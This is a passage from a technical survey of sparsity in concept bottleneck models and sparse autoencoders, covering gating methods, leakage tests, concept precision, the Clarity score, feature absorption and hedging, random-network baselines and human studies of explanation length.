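| VLG-CBM | 3,019 of about 4,300 | 78.8% | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| No gate | 3,000 of 3,000 | 79.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| ReLU gate | 48 of 3,000 | 79.1% | 30.5% | 74.6% |
| JumpReLU gate | 43 of 3,000 | 79.5% | 31.2% | 74.6% |
| TopK gate | 42 of 3,000 | 79.3% | 32.1% | 75.0% |

The VLG-CBM models in this table have about five weights per class, yet thousands of concepts are active on each ImageNet image. One reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which together use most of the concepts in the dictionary. The other is that these models score concepts by similarity, and the similarity between an image and a concept is almost never exactly zero. "Webbed feet" might score 0.2 on a photograph of a robin, whereas an absent concept in the invented bird table had an activation of zero.

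Few readers would have to check all 3,019 concepts. Most have no weight for the predicted class and matter only for explaining why it scored higher than the other classes, most of which probably scored far lower.

Even a short list of concepts for a class can be wrong for a particular image. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of a model that recognises an elephant and then activates "tusks" and "wrinkled skin", although neither may be visible. A weight penalty cannot fix this, because tusks are a relevant concept for the class. The proposed model gives each image its own on-off gates and also scores small details, such as tusks, on separate patches of the image. It uses a detail only if the larger concept it belongs to, such as "elephant", is also active.

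Schrodi and colleagues use a simpler gate. Their model learns its concepts from a trained classifier's activations and shows them to people as image crops. It then processes each image in three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between the image's activations and each concept.
2. Subtract a learned offset, which differs between concepts but is the same for every image, and set negative results to zero.
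3. Compute the class scores from whatever remains, using sparse weights.

The ReLU version applies an elastic net penalty (99% l1) to the result of step 2. Training doesn't change the similarities, so this penalty can only work by raising the offsets. The JumpReLU and TopK versions work as they do in sparse autoencoders.

On ImageNet, the gates cut the list from 3,000 concepts to fewer than 50 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An earlier version of the work, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024), used only the ReLU gate and reached 79.0% accuracy with an average of 21 active concepts. The reduction was smaller on birds, where about a third of the 200 concepts stayed active, leaving more than 60 to read for each photograph.

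In early experiments, sparsity also made the models rely too heavily on a single concept, so Schrodi and colleagues randomly switched off some of the surviving concepts during training. This spread each decision over more concepts and sometimes improved accuracy.

### Total activation and how it is spread

Ranjbar and colleagues' language-model modules, called Gated Concept Adapters, have two penalties on the same activations. One is the l1 penalty, here the average absolute activation. The other is the entropy −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_D ln p_D), where p₁ to p_D are the concepts' shares of the total absolute activation. The exponential of this entropy is the Shannon effective number from the previous section, so the entropy penalty directly favours a smaller effective number of concepts.

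Ranjbar and colleagues use both because l1 controls the size of the activations and entropy controls how they are spread. Three sets of four activations show the difference:

| Activations | Sum | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 |
| 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 | 0.82 |

The first and third rows have the same l1 penalty, although one concept dominates only in the third. The first two rows have the same entropy, although the activations in the second are ten times weaker. The scale loophole described earlier therefore does not reduce the entropy term. It does reduce the l1 term, because the training objective has no penalty on the output weights.

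Ranjbar and colleagues removed one penalty at a time from a model that labels short texts with 28 emotions. The model has 672 concept dimensions, 56 for each of its 12 layers. Macro-F1, in the last column, is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| Penalties used | Activation held by the ten strongest concepts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.0% | 0.453 |
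| All except l1 | 7.6% | 0.455 |
| All except entropy | 12.0% | 0.462 |
| None | 6.8% | 0.450 |

At the strengths tested, removing the l1 term undid most of the concentration, while removing the entropy term made little difference. The differences in macro-F1 were no larger than the variation between training runs. An ordinary fine-tuned network scored 0.523 on the same task, so the loss of accuracy comes from the bottleneck rather than the penalties.

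The l1 penalty concentrated the activations but not the concepts' influence on the label. With the penalty, deleting the ten concepts that most supported a label lowered its probability by 0.29 more than deleting ten at random. Without it, the difference was slightly larger, at 0.32.

Even with every penalty in place, the ten strongest concepts hold only 13% of the activation, so a person who read only those would miss most of it. The result depends heavily on the task. In a model that detects toxic comments, trained with a stronger l1 penalty, the ten strongest concepts held 96% of the activation, and about 22 concepts had activations above 0.1. In a model that fills in missing verbs, about 546 of 768 concepts were above 0.1. Ranjbar and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since choosing a word from a whole vocabulary needs more evidence than choosing among a few labels.

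### Leakage and the random-concept test

Leakage is information about the answer that concept activations carry beyond the concepts' stated meaning. Suppose a model gives "red wing" a value of 0.71 on one species and 0.74 on another. Both values mean the wing is red, but the output layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. One such difference is weak evidence, but a model with hundreds of concepts can combine many of them.

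In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues tested a concept layer with random weights, training only the output layer. A pretrained network (the backbone) turned each image into d numbers, and each "concept" was a randomly weighted sum of these numbers.

The case d = 2 shows why this can work. Let the backbone's outputs be z₁ and z₂, and let the random concepts be A = z₁ + 2z₂ and B = 3z₁ − z₂. Neither concept has a meaning, but (A + 2B)/7 equals z₁ and (3A − B)/7 equals z₂. An output layer that can use both concepts can therefore compute anything a linear classifier could compute directly from the backbone's outputs.

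Srivastava and colleagues prove more generally that, with k random concepts, the expected squared error in copying a linear classifier on d-dimensional backbone features is at most a constant times (1 − k/d), and is zero once k is at least d. A model with enough concepts can therefore match that classifier's accuracy regardless of how its concepts are named.

Limiting the number of concepts reduces this kind of leakage, because the output layer can no longer combine enough of them to recover the backbone's outputs. If each class could use only A or only B, the output layer could recover neither z₁ nor z₂. The table compares the accuracy of the random layer and VLG-CBM with an average of five nonzero weights per class (an NEC of 5). For the random layer, it also gives the average accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30.

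| Images and backbone | Random, limit of 5 | Random, limits of 5 to 30 | VLG-CBM, limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 77.5% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 39.6% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 40.1% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

In the last row, the random layer averaged 73.4%, close to the 76.7% of the ordinary network without a bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the random layer also came close to the best accuracy once the limit was loose enough.

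With a CLIP backbone, a limit of five concepts clearly distinguished random concepts from trained ones. The difference was much smaller when the backbone had already learned the same bird species, and random concepts still reached 68.9% accuracy, well above the 53.5% of a label-free model under the same limit. Such a backbone probably separates the species so well that even a random mixture of its outputs contains a lot of information about them. Good accuracy under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence against leakage unless a random layer does much worse on the same backbone.

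Limiting the number of active concepts has a similar effect. Schrodi and colleagues compared their learned concepts with random ones while reducing the number of concepts that TopK keeps for each image. Accuracy fell quickly with random concepts but stayed high with learned ones.

Limiting the number of active concepts cannot rule out leakage altogether, because the choice of which concepts are active also carries information. As calculated earlier, specifying which 6 of 312 concepts are active takes about 40 bits, while specifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8. In principle, a model could assign each species its own arbitrary set of six concepts and classify perfectly even if none of those concepts were present in the image.

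Panousis and Marcos (2026) used CLIP to score how well the names of the 312 human-labelled bird attributes matched each photograph. They measured the scores by AUC, the probability that an example with the attribute scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. CLIP's scores reached only 0.540, while a predictor trained on the human labels reached 0.882. Yet bottleneck models built on the two sets of scores classified birds about equally well. With the hard-concrete gates described earlier, whose penalty approximates L0, the CLIP version was slightly more accurate, at 76.6% against 73.5%.

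Panousis and Marcos treat wrongly active concepts as a measurable sign of leakage, but the sign is imperfect. A concept can be wrongly active because of noise that carries no information about the species, and a correctly active concept can still leak information through the exact strength of its activation, as in the "red wing" example.

### How many active concepts are right

To measure the sign directly, Panousis and Marcos computed concept precision, the share of active concepts that annotators had marked as present in the image. They compared an l1-penalised sigmoid gate, the hard-concrete gate, and the Bernoulli gate, each using either CLIP's scores or the supervised predictor's. The table gives the results on birds with ViT-B/16, the smaller of two CLIP image encoders. The "right" column is the average number of active concepts times the average precision, so it is approximate.

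| Concept scores and gate | Active, of 312 | Right | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, l1 | 6 | 1 | 0.181 | 58.7% |
| CLIP, L0 | 51 | 7 | 0.148 | 76.6% |
| CLIP, Bernoulli | 14 | 3 | 0.196 | 69.7% |
| Supervised, l1 | 23 | 10 | 0.444 | 71.2% |
| Supervised, L0 | 56 | 18 | 0.331 | 73.5% |
| Supervised, Bernoulli | 12 | 6 | 0.527 | 69.6% |

The l1 model on CLIP scores has the fewest active concepts. It leaves 98.0% of them inactive, so a person has about six to read for each photograph, but only about one of the six is right. The supervised Bernoulli model is much more useful, even though it has about twelve active concepts, because about six of them are right.

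The reported figures imply that annotators marked about 32 of the 312 attributes as present on an average photograph. Picking attributes at random would therefore give a precision of about 0.10, and none of the CLIP models more than doubled that. Binary accuracy, a common measure that counts every correct yes or no, is misleading here because a model that never activated any concept would score about 90%. The l1 model that uses CLIP scores gets 88.2%, and the supervised Bernoulli model gets 90.1%.

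The source of the concept scores made a bigger difference than the choice of gate. Only the species labels trained the gates, so training did not directly reward opening a gate for a concept that was present. An absent concept usually has a supervised score near zero, so opening its gate adds little to the answer. Its CLIP score can be as high as that of a present concept, so opening its gate can still help to separate the species. This difference probably explains most of the gap in precision.

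A larger image encoder, ViT-L/14, raised accuracy but hardly changed precision. The L0 model on CLIP scores reached 83.2%, the highest accuracy of any gated model on birds, with a precision of 0.153.

The SUN dataset of scene images has 102 attributes and 700 kinds of scene. CLIP's attribute scores were better on these images, with an AUC of 0.748, but precision was still low. With ViT-B/16, the l1 model on CLIP scores had about 19 active attributes, of which about 3 were correct, and the supervised Bernoulli model had about 14, of which 4 or 5 were correct. Among the supervised models, L0 was more precise than l1 on scenes (0.258 against 0.227) but less precise on birds. Panousis and Marcos don't recommend any one gate, since more tuning might change the ranking again.

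Models that penalise weights had the same problem. Panousis and Marcos gave them the 312 bird attributes and counted a concept as active when its contribution to the predicted class passed a threshold. With ViT-L/14, the label-free model had a precision of 0.169 and the post-hoc model 0.109, about what random picking would give. Changing the strength of the post-hoc model's penalty changed its sparsity and accuracy but left its precision at 0.10 to 0.11. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods, because their designers intended them for much larger sets of automatically generated concepts. But moving from weights to gates didn't solve the problem either, since the Bernoulli gate on CLIP scores reached a precision of only 0.183 with the same encoder.

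Better labels look more promising. VLG-CBM trains its concept layer on labels from an object detector, which must draw a box around each concept it reports. When Srivastava and colleagues checked these labels against human ones on bird images, about 72% of the concepts the detector reported were present, and it found about 97% of the concepts that were present. These figures describe the training labels, and the finished model's precision could be lower.

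### The Clarity score

Panousis and Marcos combine sparsity, precision and accuracy in one score, called Clarity. Sparsity here is the share of concepts that are inactive on an image. If S, P and A are the three values, each between 0 and 1, Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

An image with no active concepts counts as having a precision of zero, so a model can't raise its score by activating no concepts on difficult images. Panousis and Marcos also use Clarity to choose the threshold for each gate, including those in the table above. The rows therefore compare each model at its own best setting rather than at equal sparsity.

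Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any of its three parts is low. For the l1 model on CLIP scores, the parts are 0.980, 0.181 and 0.587. Their ordinary average is 0.58, but Clarity is 0.36. The supervised Bernoulli model has a Clarity of 0.69. Panousis and Marcos argue that a harmonic mean is appropriate because the three qualities cannot make up for one another. In their view, a short list of false concepts is not an explanation, even if the model is accurate. Clarity also closely tracked trust in their study with people.

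They also prefer a single score to a Pareto frontier, which lists the models that no other model beats on every measure. They are right that a frontier of accuracy and sparsity alone hides false concepts, but adding precision as a third measure would reveal them without combining the measures into one score. A single score can also hide which measure is low. The post-hoc model and an ungated supervised model with a very high threshold have nearly the same Clarity, 0.25 and 0.26. The post-hoc model identifies 55.5% of birds correctly, but most of the concepts it activates are false (precision 0.109). Most of the supervised model's active concepts are true (precision 0.878), but it identifies only 15.4% of birds correctly.

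Clarity also changes little with the number of active concepts. With a precision of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.7, going from 6 active concepts to 23 out of 312 lowers clarity by less than 0.01, even though a person would have almost four times as many concepts to read. The drop is small because the share of inactive concepts only falls from 98% to 93%. Panousis and Marcos report that leaving sparsity out of the score gave the same ranking of models.

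The score also does not measure recall, the share of true concepts that the model activates. The omission is deliberate, since a useful explanation need not mention everything in the picture. But a model that reports two true attributes and omits thirty others can have perfect precision.

### Precision rises as the list gets shorter

Within each gated method, precision generally rose with sparsity. The pattern is clearest in a simpler test, in which Panousis and Marcos kept only the highest-scoring concepts for each bird photograph and retrained the output layer. These results are for ViT-L/14.

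| Concepts kept | Supervised: precision | Supervised: accuracy | CLIP: precision | CLIP: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 22.6% | 0.22 | 21.7% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 34.1% | 0.21 | 28.2% |
| 16 | 0.68 | 47.8% | 0.19 | 34.2% |
| 32 | 0.55 | 60.7% | 0.17 | 43.2% |
| 64 | 0.38 | 70.8% | 0.14 | 50.6% |

Shortening the list removes the lowest-scoring concepts. When the scores are accurate, these are mostly wrong, so precision rises. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because a list of 64 concepts cannot have a precision much above 0.5 if only about 32 attributes are present. With CLIP's scores, even the top four concepts are usually wrong, so shortening the list helps very little.

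The pattern also doesn't hold between methods. The l1 model on CLIP scores is sparser but less precise than every supervised model in the earlier table.

Learned gates restore accuracy at high sparsity but lose some precision. With ViT-L/14, a supervised model that applied a threshold to its concept scores had about 10 active concepts, of which about 8 were right, and identified 46.9% of the birds. The supervised Bernoulli model had about 11 active concepts, of which about 6 were right, and identified 77.5%. The gates selected concepts that separate the species better but are more often absent from the photograph. Panousis and Marcos suggest adding a penalty for wrong active concepts to the training objective, but they have not yet tested this.

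## What the penalty does to learned concepts

The latents of a sparse autoencoder start with no meaning, so training can lower the penalty by changing what they mean. A fixed list of named concepts doesn't allow this. People can check whether a named concept, such as "webbed feet", is in the photograph each time it is active.

### One latent for a red square

As calculated earlier, when an input contains two perpendicular concepts, using one latent halfway between them instead of one for each lowers the l1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41, with the same reconstruction. The penalty therefore favours a composite latent for "red square" over separate latents for "red" and "square". A penalty on the number of active latents also favours the composite, since one latent is active instead of two.

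If the dictionary keeps "red" and "square" alongside the composite "red square", their meanings change. "Red" is active on red circles and red triangles but not on red squares. If half of the red things in the data are squares, the "red" latent misses half of the red things, although everything that activates it is red. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it would call it "red" and then wrongly conclude that inputs that don't activate it aren't red.

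A composite uses a latent that could represent another concept, which limits how often composites appear. With λ = 0.1 and all concepts at strength 1, a red-square composite lowers the loss by about 0.056 for each red square. Using the same latent for a concept missing from the dictionary would lower the loss by about 0.90 for each input with that concept. The composite is therefore the better use of the latent only if red squares are at least 16 times as common as the missing concept. As a dictionary grows, the concepts still missing from it become rarer, so composites should become more common.

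*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites a likely example of a composite latent. Researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a first one, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Many readers would find the "Einstein" latent more useful, so a composite isn't always harder to read than its parts.

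### Absorption

Merging two concepts takes no extra latent when one always implies the other. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, so the "short" latent can include the direction for "starts with S", and the "starts with S" latent can stay off for that token. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

A toy model has four perpendicular concepts and an l1 autoencoder with four latents. One concept is present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occur independently, the autoencoder recovers all four. When one of the rare concepts occurs only together with the common one, the rare concept's latent points along the sum of the two concepts' directions, and the common concept's latent turns off whenever the rare concept is present. The other two latents still recover their concepts.

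Chanin and colleagues also prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect. They allow the merged direction to grow longer than 1, so the penalty on an input with both concepts falls from 2 to 1. If the direction is fixed at length 1, the penalty still falls steadily, but only to 1.41.

Absorption can also be partial. When the rare concept occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the common concept's latent had a strength of 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no l1 penalty, because each latent that turns off lets another turn on.

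Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by studying tokens' first letters, because the right answer is known for every token. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind published for it, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the letter directly from the model's activations. In every autoencoder, the best latent for each letter did worse on average than the probe.

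In one autoencoder with an L0 of 59, a latent tracks "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). It activates on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for "short" and "SHORT" activates instead. This second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

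Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. If they removed the S component from that latent's direction beforehand, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the S component that the "short" latent had absorbed.

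Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including l1 and TopK autoencoders trained for the study on other models. Sparser and wider autoencoders had more of it. At a low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many tokens. At a higher L0, they missed fewer tokens but were wrong more often. The absorption rate probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely off and one other latent clearly dominates.

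A person reading the active latents for "short" has one fewer to read, but nothing on the list mentions the letter S. Chanin and colleagues worry most about latents that people might use to watch for bias or deception. A "deception" latent could be right whenever it activates but still fail to activate for a specific kind of deception that another latent has absorbed.

### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, separate latents for "algebra" and "geometry" may replace a single latent for "mathematics". In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, "starts with L" had split into two latents, one for capitals and one for lowercase. Each latent combines "starts with L" with a letter case, and because the two together cover every token that starts with L, the general latent is unnecessary.

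Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two. For L, the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, while for N it made almost no difference. They don't consider splitting a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify and some readers will want the finer distinction. But anyone interested in the general concept has to find all of its parts.

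### Too few latents, or too few active ones

Minimising reconstruction error can also distort concepts. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "duck" but none for "pond", half of all ducks are on ponds, and ponds are otherwise rare. If every concept has strength 1, a pure "duck" direction gives an average squared error of 0.5 on photographs of ducks. Adding half a unit of "pond" to the direction lowers this to 0.25, because the reconstruction is now off by half a unit on every photograph instead of by a whole unit on half of them.

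Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this effect hedging in *Feature Hedging* and find that it gets worse as dictionaries get narrower. It occurs only when concepts are correlated and the dictionary has fewer latents than concepts, and they consider both conditions almost certain to hold in language models.

A dictionary with enough latents has the same problem if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialised another autoencoder at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four concepts each gained a component of the shared one. When the correlation was negative,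 the component was negative too. In a language model, this might put a trace of "not Harry Potter" into a latent for French poetry.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger toy model has 50 concepts, of which 11 are present on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the concepts exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent was a mixture of concepts. The mixtures still reconstructed the data better than the correct dictionary limited to five active latents, with a mean squared error of 2.73 against 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, small changes away from the correct dictionary lower the error, so training moves away from that dictionary even when it starts there.

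This undermines a standard way of comparing autoencoders. Researchers usually prefer whichever design reconstructs best at a given L0, as in the tests of gated and JumpReLU autoencoders described earlier. If that L0 is too low, researchers using this rule would reject a perfect dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a suitable L0 by training autoencoders at many values and measuring how much the latents' directions overlap, using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. Latents that mix in the same concepts overlap more. In the toy model, the overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. An L0 near 200 also gave the best results on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that test whether a few latents can identify a known concept. Many published autoencoders have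 an L0 below 100.

The overlap measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at picking the best one. For one layer of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Setting L0 too high can also greatly reduce the number of concepts recovered. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic test with 128 concepts in which TopK recovered 98.4% at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50.

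In the toy model, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still gave the correct concepts, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. It therefore seems safer to start with a weak penalty and strengthen it.

Even with the right L0, an autoencoder may fail to recover the concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common. With 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions,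 the concept directions overlap heavily, whereas those in the 50-concept model were perpendicular.

If an L0 of about 200 is right for a language model, a person has about 200 latents to read for every token. Retraining at an L0 of 20 would drop the weakest entries and also change what the remaining latents mean.

### Latents that are active on much of the text

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, reflect something in the model's activations and aren't just created by training the autoencoder. Some researchers have added penalties to remove such latents, because a latent that is active so often looks like a failure if concepts are rare. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents, and trained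 a new autoencoder on what was left. It had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect.

Many dense latents form the pairs of nearly opposite directions described earlier. Each pair represents a single quantity, so a person who counted both latents would count it twice. Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of information that dense latents carry:

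- the token's position in its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text
- whether the token is a content word, such as a noun or verb, in early layers
- how uncertain the model is about the next token
- the first letter of the next token, which accounts for 21 latents, a fifth of the dense ones in the late layer
- which of a text's topics is currently under discussion.

Latents of the last kind have no fixed meaning. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and had a second language model judge which of the pair's two topics the resulting text matched. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

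The removal experiment is strong evidence that the signal is real, but it doesn't show that every dense latent is a concept. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. Because dense latents are so often active together, they may also span the right subspace without their individual directions matching concepts. They give little help to someone comparing inputs because they are active on so many of them, like "feathers" in the earlier table of birds.

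### Random networks and random directions

A sparse latent with a clear description does not by itself show that a network has learned a concept, because autoencoders trained on random networks can also produce such latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to judge where the latent was active in other text. For the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between trained and random networks. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

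Latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as more abstract concepts would. Heap and colleagues consider the possible explanation that text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that a random network preserves this structure. If so, a sparse latent can describe a real property of the text without showing that the network learned anything.

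The result doesn't hold everywhere. Smaller random networks scored lower, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also cite a chess study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B. The third column is the accuracy of identifying a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single best latent, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column scores how well one fact, such as the country Paris is in, can be edited without changing others.

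| Part of the autoencoder held random | Variance explained | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions, with limited movement | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions, fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder, fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the second row, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These latents scored 0.88 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. L0 is the same in every row, so sparsity cannot distinguish the trained autoencoder from the others.

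Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the random versions "match" the trained ones. Across their models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for identifying concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. The second row is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept. In both the second and third rows, the encoder is free to learn what each latent responds to, so good descriptions are less surprising.

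The last row is the hardest to explain away, because training adjusted only each latent's threshold and direction, yet about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7 on automated descriptions. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should have to beat these baselines clearly. For autoencoders on vision models, Chiaburu and colleagues also found no correlation among the standard measures, or between them and an automated description score.

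### Agreement between training runs

If latents correspond to concepts that a model really uses, two autoencoders trained on that model should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared between runs. ReLU autoencoders with an l1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, which is a point in favour of the older l1 method.

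The learned concepts also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier. The paper also cites evidence that latents which vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across runs. Different runs may therefore find the same plane but different axes within it, like the turned axes in the earlier example of two concepts.

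Two runs can make the same mistake. Absorption lowers the penalty in every run, so both could learn a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short". Rocchi and colleagues propose checking whether a few latents can together reproduce the directions of concepts that people have named. An autoencoder that fails this test for expected concepts is suspect, but it could pass and still be wrong about concepts nobody has named.

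### Nested dictionaries

The best-known fix for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several nested dictionaries of increasing size in one autoencoder. If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, and so must the first 4,000 and the full 16,000.

Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one. On the token "short", with both concepts at strength 1, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if its "starts with S" latent is active and 2 if that latent is inactive. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for each such token, far more than the 0.59λ it removes from the l1 penalty at ordinary values of λ. If both latents are in the smallest dictionary, "short" can absorb "starts with S" as before.

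*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested autoencoders tend to be best or nearly best at identifying concepts from a few latents, removing a chosen concept, and removing spurious correlations. Their performance also stays the same or improves as dictionaries grow. But nesting does not ensure that the same useful latents appear in every run or at every sparsity level.

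Training the nested design requires computing a reconstruction for every nested size, and the results can be worse for some concepts. In the synthetic test with 3,200 concepts of varying frequency, it recovered slightly more of the moderately common concepts than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did, but missed some of the most common ones. It was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% overall. The small inner dictionaries also have fewer latents than there are concepts, which causes hedging, so a design that prevents absorption can mix correlated concepts instead. *Feature Hedging* proposes a modified nested design to address this.

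## Whether shorter lists help people

Discussions of how long an explanation should be often cite two numbers from psychology. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, noted that people can usually repeat back about seven items, such as digits, after hearing them once. Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, put the limit at about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Both counted chunks, and what fits in a chunk depends on the person. A birdwatcher might remember "webbed feet, flat bill, oily feathers" as one chunk, "duck", while someone new to birds would need three.

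These limits apply to items that people have to remember. A list of active concepts stays on the screen, so a reader can check "webbed feet" against the photograph, move on to the next concept and come back later. Checking twelve concepts takes longer than checking four, but the reader doesn't have to remember all twelve.

Memory matters more when a person has to combine the concepts. To work out an answer from twelve contributions, they must remember a running total while reading each new number, and to see why "duck" scored higher than "goose" they need two totals. The number of concepts people can use should therefore depend on the task.

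### Working out an answer by hand

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 1,250 people without special training to estimate the price a linear model would predict for an apartment. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People's estimates were most accurate when the model used two features and they could see its weights.

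*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) argues that this result doesn't generalise, because predicting a linear model's output takes only simple multiplication and current models are far more complex. This objection is fair for a whole deep network but weaker for a concept bottleneck model, whose last step is often linear too. The experiment is good evidence that people predict that step's output better from two numbers than from eight, but it provides no evidence about the step from the image to the concepts.

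Seeing the weights also made participants worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to look at.

Other experiments used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which 600 people worked with decision sets of varying complexity. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that rules defining new intermediate terms slowed people down more than rules repeating familiar ones. If this carries over to lists of concepts, one unfamiliar latent could take more effort than several everyday words, and counting the concepts would not show that difference.

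### Finding concepts in a photograph

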